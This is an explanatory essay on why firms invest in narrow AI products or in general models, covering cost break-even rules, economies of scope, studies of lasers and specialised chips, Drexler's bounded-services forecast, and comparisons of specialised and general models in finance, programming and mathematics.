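# Why commercial incentives push firms toward narrow products or general systems

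## The choice between a narrow product and a general system

A company can fund research on one product or on a general capability that may serve many products later. Industrial laboratories faced this choice long before anyone sold software, and economists have argued over it since the 1950s. The choice has become very costly in artificial intelligence (AI), because a few companies train models that can do many tasks, but the companies can name paying customers for only some of those tasks.

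A software firm that wants to sell a contract review tool can collect a few thousand contracts, pay lawyers to mark the risky clauses, and build a program that only finds such clauses. Another firm can train a model on text from across the internet. That model will also review contracts, though nobody designed it to, and it will translate letters and write computer programs. The software firm knows its customers before it starts, while the other firm must find most of its customers after it has already spent far more.

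Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of general models, brought them into competition with specialist legal software by releasing a plugin that reviews contracts, flags risks and sorts nondisclosure agreements. After the release, in early February 2026, shares of Thomson Reuters, the owner of the legal research service Westlaw, fell more than 17 percent in a day, as Marchese reported in *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*. People who buy legal software were less sure than investors that the plugin threatened specialist vendors. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026), Mark Allen of the property company Zillow described some specialist tools as "glorified prompts" for somebody else's model. Sheena Ferrari, a former head of legal operations at several technology companies,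 replied in effect that the plugin would be expensive too, because she would have to hire someone to make it work, and that the specialist vendors had already spent millions of dollars connecting their products to other office software.

The specialists did not collapse either. Investors valued Harvey, a start-up that sells AI to law firms, at $8 billion when the plugin came out. Seven months later, Harvey raised money at a $15.5 billion valuation and had passed $400 million in annual recurring revenue, according to *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026).

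A **narrow product** is a system that a firm builds and sells for one task or one industry. A **general system** is meant to do many different tasks, including some its makers did not plan for. Most real systems lie somewhere between the two. Harvey's software handles drafting, search and review for litigation as well as mergers, but it does only legal work. AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules, is harder to place because it can be used for many problems in biology but cannot write text. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts it as general-purpose because biologists can adapt such models to many problems, such as finding where a small molecule binds to a protein. A firm's decision about where to invest depends on how many paying uses a system can serve with modest extra work, and a system confined to one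 science may serve many.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), at the far end of the scale, usually means a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, dates the term to 1997, when it marked a contrast with "expert systems", rule-based programs that worked only in narrow applications. The institute argues that the promise of imminent AGI keeps investment flowing to large-scale AI, and it cites a report that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft once defined AGI by $100 billion in profits. The argument surely has some merit, but general models also have customers. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, fourteen times that of a year earlier, and a sales pitch to investors cannot by itself account for that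 revenue.

### General research, general models and the products on top

People who say that a company "invests in general AI" may mean any of three things, and a good deal of confusion follows.

General research produces methods or knowledge that many systems can use. For example, Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design behind most leading models, in 2017, and anyone can use the idea without buying anything from Google. A general model is a particular, very large set of numbers that a firm has paid to produce through training. A narrow product packages a general model with the instructions, data connections and screens that one group of buyers needs. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that connects several models to a chat window, web access and other software.

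A company can build a narrow product on a general model, as several have done for legal work. Anthropic launched a legal offering in May 2026, Google in August, OpenAI in September and Microsoft in October. Ambrogi (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, found essentially the same design in all four: a set of legal skills or agents, plus connectors to the specialist products lawyers already use. Each company had added a legal layer to a model that also serves programmers and accountants. Microsoft describes its layer as more than a set of prompts because it ties legal reasoning to features of Word such as tracked changes, but the layer is still small compared with the model. Such a launch is therefore very weak evidence of what a company's researchers work on.

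Harvey mixes the levels in another way, by selling a narrow product and buying much of its general capability. OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes how Harvey sends legal material to one of OpenAI's general models and turns the output into documents. That makes Harvey a *downstream firm*, one that buys a general technology and builds its own product with it. But Harvey also researches how to make models better at long legal tasks.

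A **frontier lab** is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. That standard rises, so a lab can fall behind even if its models don't get worse. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026) divides the industry into infrastructure (chips and data centers), models, and applications. It lists four markets in which a lab may recover its investment: businesses, consumers, governments, and the company's own internal use. A company that uses its own model to target advertisements better, for example, gains from general capability without selling the model.

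### What a firm pays once and what it pays with each use

**Compute** is the computing power a company uses to train models, run experiments and serve customers. It is Anthropic's largest expense, and how a lab uses it explains much of why general systems can be profitable.

To make a general model, developers gather text, images and other material, remove duplicates and some of the harmful content, and feed the rest to a neural network, a web of simple processing units with adjustable connections. Whenever the network makes a mistake, the training algorithm slightly changes the strength of the connections, and it repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. This stage, called pretraining, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to Bengio and colleagues. It produces a base model with broad knowledge and no particular job. Developers then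 improve the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers, and engineers add an interface, filters and tools. The resources needed to build a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

**Adaptation** fits a general system to one use through further training, added tools, or integration with a customer's software. Harvey did this in 2026 with Kimi K3, an *open-weight model*, meaning that anyone can download and adapt its trained parameters. Harvey gave the model about 1,750 simulated legal assignments, each with a folder of client documents and a marking scheme, and rewarded it for satisfying the scheme without wasting effort. The training used about 150 chips for two months, or roughly 216,000 chip-hours. Pretraining a leading model takes at least a hundred times as many chips. At an assumed rental price of $5 per chip-hour, Harvey's training would cost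 about $1.1 million, excluding pay for engineers and for the experts who wrote and corrected the training material.

A cheap adaptation nearly doubled the share of unseen assignments that the model completed on Harvey's own legal benchmark, raising it by nine percentage points. These figures imply that the original model fully passed about one assignment in ten and the adapted model about one in five. A failed assignment may still contain useful work, because the model must meet every criterion to pass, and each assignment has about fifty on average.

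A lab pays for pretraining once, however many customers it finds. The lab or a downstream firm then pays for adaptation once for each use, and someone pays for inference, the computation needed to answer each request. Whether one large bill for pretraining costs less than many small bills for separate narrow systems depends on the number of uses and how much adaptation each needs.

In practice, a firm pays for training once per generation of model, since a rival's newer model can make an old one hard to sell. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, have moved some of the cost from training to use. Adapting a model to a narrow task can move some of that cost back to training. For a product that extracts facts from large sets of documents, Harvey trained another open-weight model and reported better answers than the strongest alternatives at about a tenth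 of the cost per entry. A firm with enough volume may therefore pay for a narrow adaptation just to lower its running costs, even where a general model could already do the job.

### Research, development and who keeps the gain

Statisticians usually sort the work behind a new technology by its purpose. *Basic research* seeks new knowledge with no particular application in view, while *applied research* seeks it for a practical aim. *Development* uses existing knowledge to make or improve a product or process. A study of why larger neural networks learn better would be basic research. Harvey's search for a reward that makes a model complete legal assignments is applied research, and building the connections to office software that Ferrari had in mind is development.

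How far work is from becoming a product is a separate matter from how many products it could serve, so basic research does not always lead to general systems, nor development to narrow products. Much of the money that goes into a frontier model pays for development, the engineering of known methods at enormous scale, yet the resulting model has thousands of uses. A drug company may do quite basic research on a single disease. A firm may therefore be willing to wait a long time for a product but unwilling to fund work that isn't aimed at a specific one, or the reverse.

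A firm's potential earnings also depend on *appropriability*, the share of an invention's value that its inventor can keep. The rest is *spillover*, which benefits others who have not paid for it. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot paid to train Kimi K3, and Harvey could start from the finished weights. Moonshot can still keep some of the value through its licence, which requires companies that sell access to models as a service to make a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million in any twelve months, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*. Even a lab that keeps its weights secret loses some value, because a competitor can train a cheaper model on the secret model's answers, a technique called distillation.

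### Who pays the frontier labs

Some labs are funded by a parent company's profits. Google and Meta pay for their AI research mainly with money from their advertising businesses. Such a parent can wait a long time for a result, but its money is limited too. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted Google's plan to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, belongs to the rocket maker SpaceX, which raised $85.7 billion by selling shares to the public that same month, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

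Anthropic has no such parent and depends on its own sales and on outside investors. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) calculates from the filing that the company had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public in October 2026, and still held $131 billion. In November it sold shares at $83 each. Together with a private placement, the sale raised about $119.5 billion and implied a company value of about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Anthropic is profit-seeking, but as a public benefit corporation it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

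OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is also funded by both sales and investors. In early December 2026 it was still private and had lowered the valuation it was seeking to $1.25 trillion. Harvey has raised just over $1.5 billion since its launch in 2022, about one percent of what Anthropic raised before going public.

Harvey and OpenAI differed in timing as well as size. Harvey had a particular kind of customer in mind from the start. OpenAI, founded in 2015 as a nonprofit, did research for about five years before it sold access to a general model. A charity may fund such research because it believes in the work, and a rich parent company may fund it because it has the money. Under what conditions does a profit-seeking firm pay for general capability before it has a product?

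## When one general system costs less than many narrow ones

The simplest explanation is cost. A firm may pay for general capability in advance if it expects that capability to replace enough separate products. The next few paragraphs illustrate this with hypothetical numbers.

### A break-even rule

Suppose that a firm wants to serve N uses, such as contract review, translation and bookkeeping. It can build a narrow system for each use at a cost of c. Or it can spend F once on a general system and then a on adapting that system to each use. The general project succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the firm has lost F and builds the narrow systems as before. The expected cost of trying is therefore

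F + p × aN + (1 − p) × cN

and the cost of never trying is cN. Trying is cheaper on average when

**N > F / (p(c − a))**

The general system saves the firm c − a on each use it serves, but only if the project succeeds, so the expected saving per use is p(c − a). The firm needs enough uses for the expected savings to cover F.

Suppose a general system costs $200 million to build (F) plus $2 million for each use (a), while a narrow system costs $10 million for each use (c). A general system that is sure to work saves $8 million per use and pays for itself at 25 uses. If it has only a one in four chance of working, the expected saving drops to $2 million per use and the firm needs 100 uses to break even. At 100 uses, both plans cost $1 billion on average, but the general project costs $400 million if it works and $1.2 billion if it fails, because the firm must then build the narrow systems too.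 A firm that could not survive a $1.2 billion bill should build the narrow systems from the start, while a firm with richer backers can afford to gamble.

High adaptation costs weaken the case for a general system as much as a low chance of success does. Even if the system is certain to succeed, the firm needs 50 uses to break even when the adaptation cost a is 6, and 200 when a is 9. If adapting the general system costs as much as building a narrow one, no number of uses will make the general system cheaper.

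A firm has *economies of scope* when it can make several products together for less than it would cost to make them separately. (Economies of *scale* come from making more of the same product.) Economies of scope depend on an input that the products can share, here the general system. Knowledge is an unusually good input to share because a firm that uses it in one market still has all of it for the next, which isn't true of an input such as oven space.

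### What adaptation costs

Computer vision offers some evidence on the size of a. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* summarises a study of 414 workplace visual tasks. The researchers surveyed workers about how well a system would have to perform, estimated the cost of customising a general vision model to that standard, and compared that cost with the workers' pay. In one hypothetical case, a small bakery employs five bakers at $48,000 a year each, and about 6 percent of their work is checking the quality of ingredients. Automating the checks would save the bakery about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost.

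In a study based on 2022 wages, employers acting one by one could profitably automate tasks that account for only 23 percent of the pay for visual work. If suppliers served whole industries at competitive prices, the figure could reach 88 percent. AI has become much cheaper since 2022, so 23 percent is probably too low by now, but the gap between the two figures is more informative than either one. Thousands of bakeries could use nearly the same inspection system, but no single small bakery has a reason to pay for it. A large number of potential buyers is valuable only to a firm that can reach them all.

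People who use an adapted system may see little of what it cost to adapt. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) describes an assistant at the bank Morgan Stanley that summarises a client meeting and drafts the follow-up email in seconds, which used to take an adviser half an hour. To support the assistant, the bank maintains data pipelines that satisfy regulators, procedures for managing the model's risks, and a group of specialists who oversee all of it. A lab that sells a model to such a bank pays almost none of these costs, but it should still count them, because a customer who must spend heavily on integration will pay less for the model.

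### Uses that nobody would have built for

The rule favors general systems by assuming that the adapted system does each job as well as a narrow one would, that the firm keeps all of the savings, and that the delay between spending and earning costs nothing. But its most important omission makes general systems look worse than they are, because N includes only uses for which the firm would otherwise have built a narrow system and leaves out any others the general system could serve.

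Suppose a national archive would pay 5 for a system that transcribes old handwriting. A narrow system costs 10, so nobody builds it. Adapting a general system costs only 2, which leaves a gain of 3. For a firm with only ten ordinary uses, a general system saves 80 but costs 200 to develop, so under the rule the firm would drop the project. Gains from forty uses like the archive's would cover the remaining 120. A firm that considered only its existing products would turn down a sound investment.

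Unfortunately, these are also the hardest uses to foresee. Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, points out that an invention's later uses often depend on other inventions that nobody has made yet. A computer designer may understand every circuit in the machine and know nothing about how an insurance office handles claims. Bresnahan's term for what one firm knows about the possibilities of other firms and industries is *entrepreneurial knowledge*, and he treats it as a probability in a small model. In simplified notation, an invention costs r to develop and earns its inventor V by itself. Combined with some other invention it creates a further value W, of which the inventor gets a share s. If the inventor puts the chance of finding such a partner at k, the invention is worth making when

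V + s × k × W > r

Suppose r is 10, V is 8, W is 20, and the inventor would get half of W. If k is 0.1, the inventor expects to lose 1 and does nothing. Once another firm starts selling the complementary invention, the inventor can inspect it, and k might rise to 0.5. The inventor then expects to gain 3, though neither the technology nor its cost has changed.

Bresnahan finds that in office automation, firms have seldom planned a general technology around its future applications, because few knew enough about one another. An early product for one specific purpose can help even if it is far from ideal, because suppliers learn what customers want and customers learn what the technology can do. Selling a narrow product may therefore be a fairly cheap way to find out how many applications (N) a general system could serve.

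### Broad and deep demand

A firm that knew N exactly would still need to know how large each market is. Demand is *broad* when buyers are spread over many markets of similar size, and *deep* when a few large markets contain most of them. Bresnahan and Gambardella (1998) introduced this distinction in *The division of inventive labor and the extent of the market*. Adam Smith had argued that the extent of the market limits how far people can divide up their work. Bresnahan and Gambardella argue that the effect of market growth depends on the kind of growth. When the number of markets rises, a supplier of general technology can spread its development cost over more of them, but when existing markets get bigger, each can support a technology of its own.

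A general technology fits no market perfectly, and the misfit adds a small cost to every unit. A dedicated technology has no misfit, but somebody must pay to develop one for each market. Suppose F is still 200 and c is still 10, the general project succeeds, and the misfit costs 0.1 per unit. A market of 20 units then loses 2, the same a as before. Serving fifty such markets, or 1,000 units in total, costs 300 with the general technology (200 to develop it and 100 in misfit) and 500 with dedicated ones. If the same 1,000 units were split among five markets of 200, each market would lose 20 to misfit but could have its own technology for 10. Buyers there would refuse the general technology even if somebody else had paid to develop it. General technology is therefore favoured when there are many medium-sized markets, and dedicated technology when there are a few huge buyers.

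This argument holds only if the cost of a general system's poor fit grows with use. Connecting a model to a company's files takes an engineer the same work whether the company then sends it a hundred requests or a million, and one-time costs like this give a large buyer less reason to switch to a narrow system. AI systems have both one-time costs and costs that grow with use, and Harvey's model for extracting facts from documents reduces the second kind.

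### Why some firms sell generality to others

A firm with a general technology can build finished products for each market itself, or sell the technology to downstream firms that do so. Business scholars have mostly expected such firms to enter the markets themselves. *Specializing in Generality* (Conti, Gambardella and Novelli, 2019) argues that a firm jointly chooses how general to make its technology and whether to sell it to other firms.

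The choice between narrow products and a general system depends heavily on *downstream assets*, which are the factories, sales staff, distribution and experience that a firm needs to sell finished products. 3M has used its knowledge of adhesives to make products for homes, offices and personal healthcare, and it can reuse some of its downstream assets each time it enters a related market. Echelon, an industrial automation company, developed a control system that suits lifts, cars, factories and utilities, but entering those industries would have been very expensive. Instead, it made its controller even more general and sold it to firms already in them.

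A firm in Echelon's position gains little from generality if it insists on making finished products, because it can afford to enter only one or two markets. If it sells to other firms, each additional use brings buyers who already have the necessary factories and sales staff. Demand spread across many markets also favors selling to other firms, because a supplier to ten markets of equal size avoids paying for the ten sets of downstream assets it would need to enter them itself. OpenAI was in a similar position to Echelon when it first sold access to a general model, since it had no established business in law, medicine or banking. The legal products that OpenAI and its rivals launched in 2026 are a step toward 3M's strategy.

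If generality is worth more to firms that sell to others, anything that makes finished products less attractive should lead firms to choose more general technology. Conti and colleagues tested this prediction on the American laser industry between 1993 and 2001. Lasers suit this test because some have more uses than others. Krypton fluoride lasers can drill in a factory but not treat skin, erbium glass lasers can treat skin but not drill, and alexandrite lasers can do both. Some firms sell lasers as components, others build them into finished systems, and some do both. The researchers drew 783 yearly observations of 204 firms from a trade directory that listed which lasers each firm made and whether it sold finished systems.

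Between 1994 and 1999, six states (New York, Arizona, Florida, Massachusetts, Illinois and Texas) introduced their own laser safety rules. These typically required makers of finished systems to register, pay fees, report injuries and accept inspections. Firms that sold only components avoided most of these requirements. The rules raised the cost of selling finished systems but contained nothing about how many uses a laser had. The researchers compared changes in firms' behaviour after a state introduced its rules with changes over the same years in states without new rules. This comparison removes the effects of lasting differences between states and of nationwide trends such as the spread of the internet.

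The rules discouraged finished products, and the number of firms selling laser systems in the affected states fell by about 15 percent. The main outcome measured was the probability that, in a given year, a firm both made its range of lasers more general and supplied other firms instead of entering a new market itself. That probability was initially about 14 percent.

| Firms | Change after the rules, in percentage points | Confidence interval |
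|---|---|---|
| All firms | +3 | −3.6 to +10 |
| Firms without downstream assets | just over +10 | −0.4 to +21.4 |
| Firms facing broader demand | +13 | +5.6 to +20 |
| Firms facing more concentrated demand | −8.5 | −14.1 to −2.9 |

For firms that already sold finished systems, the probability did not change. For firms without downstream assets, the estimated probability rose from 14 to about 25 percent, a large increase, but the interval around that increase just includes zero. Several checks support the comparison. A state's income, taxes, politics, lobbying and press reports of laser accidents did not predict whether it would introduce rules, and firms did not move away to escape the rules. The results also held when comparing each firm only with itself over time.

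The demand result deserves more suspicion. Conti and colleagues measured breadth as one minus the sum of the squares of each market's share of potential buyers. Four equal markets score 0.75, about the highest value in the sample. The "broader" firms in the table score 0.735, roughly what four markets with shares of 31, 31, 19 and 19 percent would score. The "more concentrated" firms score 0.711, roughly the score for shares of 41, 24, 20 and 15 percent. Such a small difference seems unlikely to have turned a rise of 13 points into a fall of 8.5. The direction of the effect agrees with Bresnahan and Gambardella, but much of its size may come from the statistical model.

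The measure of generality is also flawed. A firm counted as investing in generality whenever the average number of uses per laser in its range rose, so a firm that merely stopped making a narrow laser could qualify. The laser industry also already had a working market for components, and a firm without downstream assets cannot sell generality where other firms are not used to buying it.

### When buyers go back to specialised technology

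Suppliers of general systems can also lose the customers they have won. Early electronic machines did one job each, and even ENIAC, a 1946 computer that was universal in theory, had to be rewired by hand for each new calculation. Machines that stored their instructions could run many programs on the same hardware. Sales of these general processors funded better ones, which attracted more buyers, and this cycle continued for decades. Thompson and Spanuth (2021) argue in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* that the cycle has reversed.

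A specialised chip can be far faster at work that splits into many parallel calculations with predictable data. It also has a much smaller market, so each chip carries a larger share of the development cost. And a general processor gets better every time its owner replaces it. Suppose that a specialised chip is S times as fast as today's general processor, and that it costs as much as a series of general processors bought over T years. If general processors improve at a continuous rate of r a year, the specialised chip is the better purchase when

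S > (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

The right-hand side is the average speed of the general processors over those T years, as a multiple of today's speed. If general processors improve more slowly, this average is lower and specialised chips become more attractive.

Suppose a specialised chip does a job twice as fast as a general processor. Developing the chip costs $30 million with older manufacturing technology, and each copy costs $50 to make. A general processor costs $100, including its share of development, and its owner replaces it every four years. If a company orders 81,000 specialised chips, each costs about $420, enough to buy 4.2 general processors, or nearly 17 years' worth. From 2000 to 2004, the speed of general processors at a given price improved by about 48 percent a year. At that rate, their average speed over 17 years would be about 110 times the starting speed, making the specialised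 chip much worse value. From 2008 to 2013, the improvement was 8 percent a year. At that rate, their average speed would be about twice the starting speed, and the company would roughly break even on the specialised chips.

At the old rate of progress, the company would have had to order about a million chips. If a specialised chip does the job 100 times as fast, the slowdown cut the necessary order from about 83,000 to 15,000. These thresholds are better evidence of the direction of change than of its size, because the order of 15,000 implies keeping a chip for more than 80 years, and nobody is likely to keep one for even 17. The calculation also leaves out the cost of rewriting software. At $11 a line, rewriting a program of 45 million lines for a new chip would cost about $500 million. That cost deters companies from switching, and those that do switch will be slow to return.

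In 2013, Google estimated that its data centers would have to double in capacity if people used voice search for three minutes a day. That much expected demand made a specialized chip worthwhile, so Google designed one that runs only neural networks.

When large buyers leave a general system, those who remain are worse off. In the illustration above, 40 uses justify a general system that is sure to work. If half of them move to dedicated systems, the remaining 20 save only 160, and nobody will spend 200 on the next generation. Processor makers face the same problem with much larger sums. A factory for the next generation of chips cost about $7 billion in 2017, and the number of companies making the most advanced chips had fallen from 25 to 4 in little more than a decade. Thompson and Spanuth expect progress to slow for everyone who stays with general processors. Some will stay because specialised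 hardware would do little for their calculations, as with databases. Others need too few chips or cannot organise a joint order with similar users, although cloud computing companies can help by building specialised chips and renting them out.

While general AI models improve quickly, a narrow system built from scratch may be out of date before it has earned back its cost, as a specialised chip may be. A firm that makes its narrow system by adapting a general model faces less of this risk, because it can adapt a better model when one appears. It then pays the cost of adaptation (a) again rather than the cost of building from scratch (c). But the new model may do the job without any adaptation, in which case the firm's customers no longer need the firm.

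## Whether general models beat narrow ones at paid work

The break-even rule assumes that a general system, once adapted, does each job as well as a system built for that job alone. This was doubtful in 2019, when separate networks recognised faces, translated English and played Go, and none could do another's job. One careful forecast from that year, that bounded systems would continue to meet nearly all practical demand, has proved about half right.

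### The forecast of many bounded services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expected AI to grow into a large collection of services, each with a bounded task. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, was arguing against a popular picture in which AI research ends in a single agent that improves itself and can do anything. He thought that nobody had a strong practical reason to build such an agent. His argument has roughly five premises:

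1. Buyers pay for services. They want someone or something to drive the car or design the spacecraft, and they care about scope, quality, reliability and cost.
2. No single service needs every skill. A translation system has no use for the ability to drive.
3. Specialists are easier to produce. Organic chemistry and financial management have little to do with each other, so separate systems can learn them at the same time, and merging the daily work of chemists and accountants would gain almost nothing.
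4. Software can send each task to a suitable specialist, so that the user sees one seamless system.
5. Where no suitable service exists, AI systems that specialise in development can build one.

If all five hold, the collection can do whatever a general agent could do, and engineers can test each part separately. Drexler granted that people would probably build general agents anyway, because many dream of doing so. He argued only that commercial or military competition doesn't require it.

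The fourth premise has a concrete mechanism behind it. A network can represent a task as a long list of numbers, t, and a service as another list, s. Training adjusts these lists until suitable pairs point in nearly the same direction, which a program can check by computing

similarity = (t · s) / (|t| |s|)

The result is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for most unrelated pairs. The Chinese retailer Alibaba already used this kind of search to recommend products from a catalogue of billions.

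The third premise is the weak one. As evidence for it, Drexler cites a translation system that contained thousands of small networks called experts. A managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few experts, which specialised during training in odd details of grammar and meaning. But one company trained all the experts together and offered the result as one system, and many general language models have since used the same design. So specialisation inside a model is not evidence that customers will prefer specialised products.

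The economist Robin Hanson came to a similar expectation from the study of firms. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), he asks how "lumpy" tasks are, meaning how much efficiency a supplier would lose by splitting a big task among several services. Businesses face the same question when they decide whether to make a component or buy it. Making it is better if the work needs close coordination with the firm's main decisions, or if a contract with an outsider would be hard to write. Otherwise smaller suppliers tend to be more efficient. Marx and Engels expected each industry to end up with one monopolist, and Hanson thinks people who expect one AI to do everything are making the same mistake.

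Hanson's comparison assumes that a narrow service runs on narrow technology. Harvey's service covers only law, yet it relies on other companies' general models. The market for services can be as fragmented as Hanson expected while a handful of general models supply all of it. He also had little reason to plan for a sudden gain in generality, because he thought human-level AI was at least a century away. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records that estimate, which now looks far too long.

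### Systems that act and learning that transfers

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen makes a different argument about what buyers want. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky's proposal that advanced AI should give advice, as a mapping program does, and leave every action to people. Gwern replies that customers want to get to their destination without driving, rather than be told the best route.

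People also slow the work down. Suppose that a person accounts for a share h of the time a job takes, and the machine's part of the job becomes s times as fast. By Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, the whole job then runs

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times as fast. If a lawyer's checking takes half the time, a machine that works ten times as fast speeds up the job by a factor of only 1.8, and no machine can do better than 2. The faster the machine gets, the more its owner gains by removing the lawyer. In chess contests that allowed computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used programs to catch blunders. By about 2007 the human partners were losing games through their own errors, including slips of the mouse.

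Gwern also argues that systems that act will be more intelligent. A system that chooses what to study can pick the examples that teach it most. An agent can also decline to act, so with enough data it should do at least as well as a tool. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional strength by predicting human moves, but surpassed every human player only after playing against itself.

Gwern argues for systems that act over systems that advise, but a system that acts can still be narrow. AlphaGo could only play Go, and Drexler's collection of services has plenty of room for agents with bounded jobs. The argument supports general systems only indirectly, because doing a whole job can require several skills. Someone who handles insurance claims reads letters, checks sums, looks at photographs and writes to angry customers. Software that does the whole job without a person needs all of those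 skills, or a way to coordinate several systems that have one each.

A more direct objection is that tasks can share learning. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a forum post written more than four years after the forecast, points out that training a separate model for every task would be wasteful once training becomes expensive. Its hypothetical example supposes that automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. If a general model costs $999 billion and fitting it to each task costs $1 billion, the first task costs $1 trillion either way, but ten tasks cost $10 trillion separately and $1.009 trillion with the general model. Companies would go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost everything, a jump that Hanson did not expect.

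Drexler conceded much of this when he reviewed *Reframing Superintelligence* four years later. He had pictured specialised systems behind specialised services, but found that one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He also thought that the ease of adapting such models supported his larger picture, writing that "generality facilitates specialization." On that reading, general models prevailed as the underlying technology, but most customers still use them by buying bounded services.

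The forum post still gives firms a reason to specialise, which is that a general model costs more to run than a smaller one. After adapting a general model to a task, a firm will want to compress it as far as the task allows. A system that does a chief executive's job might need all of the model's breadth, while a translation system could do without most of it.

### Finance, programming and mathematics

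Three pairs of systems from 2023 to 2025 show how general models fared against narrow ones when performance was the only concern. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, Irsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model trained by Bloomberg, which sells financial data. The model had 50 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and about half of its training text came from Bloomberg's financial archive. On financial tasks it beat open general models, including a larger one. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) then compared the results of GPT-4, a general model from OpenAI, with Bloomberg's published results on several of the same public tests.

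| Task (scores out of 100) | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether financial news is good or bad for investors | 51 | 86 |
| Judging the mood of posts and headlines about companies | 75 | 88 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 82 | 86 |
| Finding the names of people, places and organisations | 61 | 57 |
| Answering a series of numerical questions about company reports | 43 | 76 |

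GPT-4 won four of the five tasks. OpenAI had almost certainly spent far more on training, so the table doesn't show whether breadth or scale made the difference. That hardly mattered to a bank deciding in 2023 whether to build or buy, because only the general model was available at that scale. BERT, an older and much smaller model, scored 95 on the headline task after training on that task alone, well above both of the large models. A narrow system could still win on a task simple enough for a small network to master.

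*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison, because one company, OpenAI, built both systems and tested them on the same problems. OpenAI trained o1, a general reasoning model, further on programming and designed a procedure for choosing its submissions at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The specialised system, o1-ioi, wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. The procedure grouped the programs by how they behaved, ranked them, and picked 50 to submit for each problem. Under contest rules, o1-ioi scored 213 points, about the middle of the human field. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, it scored 362, just enough for a gold medal.

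The later general model o3 scored 396 on the same problems with 50 submissions and none of the hand-built strategy. It had learned during training to write a slow but simple program and use it to check a faster one. On Codeforces, a site that rates competitive programmers, o1 had a rating of 1673, o1-ioi 2214 and o3 2724. Specialisation put o1-ioi 541 points ahead of o1, but the next general model beat it by 510.

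Google DeepMind made a similar shift from specialised to general systems in mathematics. In 2024 it tested two specialised systems on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and earned 28 of 42 points, one short of gold. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later a version of Gemini, the company's general model, solved five of the six problems and earned 35 points, enough for gold. It worked in ordinary English and within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours.

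This is the loosest of the three comparisons, because the two years had different problems and Google DeepMind had prepared Gemini with worked solutions and advice about Olympiad questions. The scores also don't reflect how the proofs were checked. Lean automatically checks the specialised systems' proofs, while people had to read and grade Gemini's. A buyer who needs certainty, such as a maker of aircraft software, might prefer the system with the lower score.

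### The best answer and the cheapest acceptable one

Most buyers are not trying to win a medal. They need work that is good enough, at a price that makes sense for the job. Suppose that a narrow model charges n for a task and gets it right with probability q, while a general model charges g and gets it right with the higher probability Q. If each mistake costs the buyer L, the general model is worth its price when

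L × (Q − q) > g − n

Suppose a narrow model costs 1 cent per task and succeeds 90 percent of the time, while a general model costs 10 cents and succeeds 95 percent of the time. The general model is then the better buy if a mistake costs more than $1.80. That makes it worth using to review merger agreements, where a missed clause costs far more, but not to label holiday photographs, where a mistake costs less.

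A buyer that can spot mistakes cheaply has a third option, which is to send every task to the narrow model and pass only the failures to the general one. The average price per task falls to about 2 cents, and the maker of the general model earns a tenth of what it would have earned from doing every task. Buyers can therefore still need the best model even when they send it only a minority of their requests.

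In *The Real Value of AI Isn't General Intelligence*, the venture capitalist Barnes (2024) expects models to become good enough and then specialise. He argues that a manufacturer does not need its robot controller to write poetry, and that a broad model will demand more power and memory and may respond more slowly. *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems*, a forum comment, adds that engineers can write thorough tests for a product that does three things, but it isn't clear how they would test one that is supposed to do anything. The same comment offers a counterargument. In software, the best search engine may earn a hundred times as much as the second best, and in a market like that even a small lead in quality can justify very high spending.

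Agents have made cost a more pressing concern because they may call a model dozens of times in one job. Many of these calls are routine, such as turning a request into a database query. Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), of the chip company Nvidia, argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* that small models should handle the routine calls. They say that running a model with 7 billion parameters costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one at least ten times its size. After studying three open-source agents, they estimated that small models could take over 40 to 70 percent of the calls, but they did not swap the models and measure the results.

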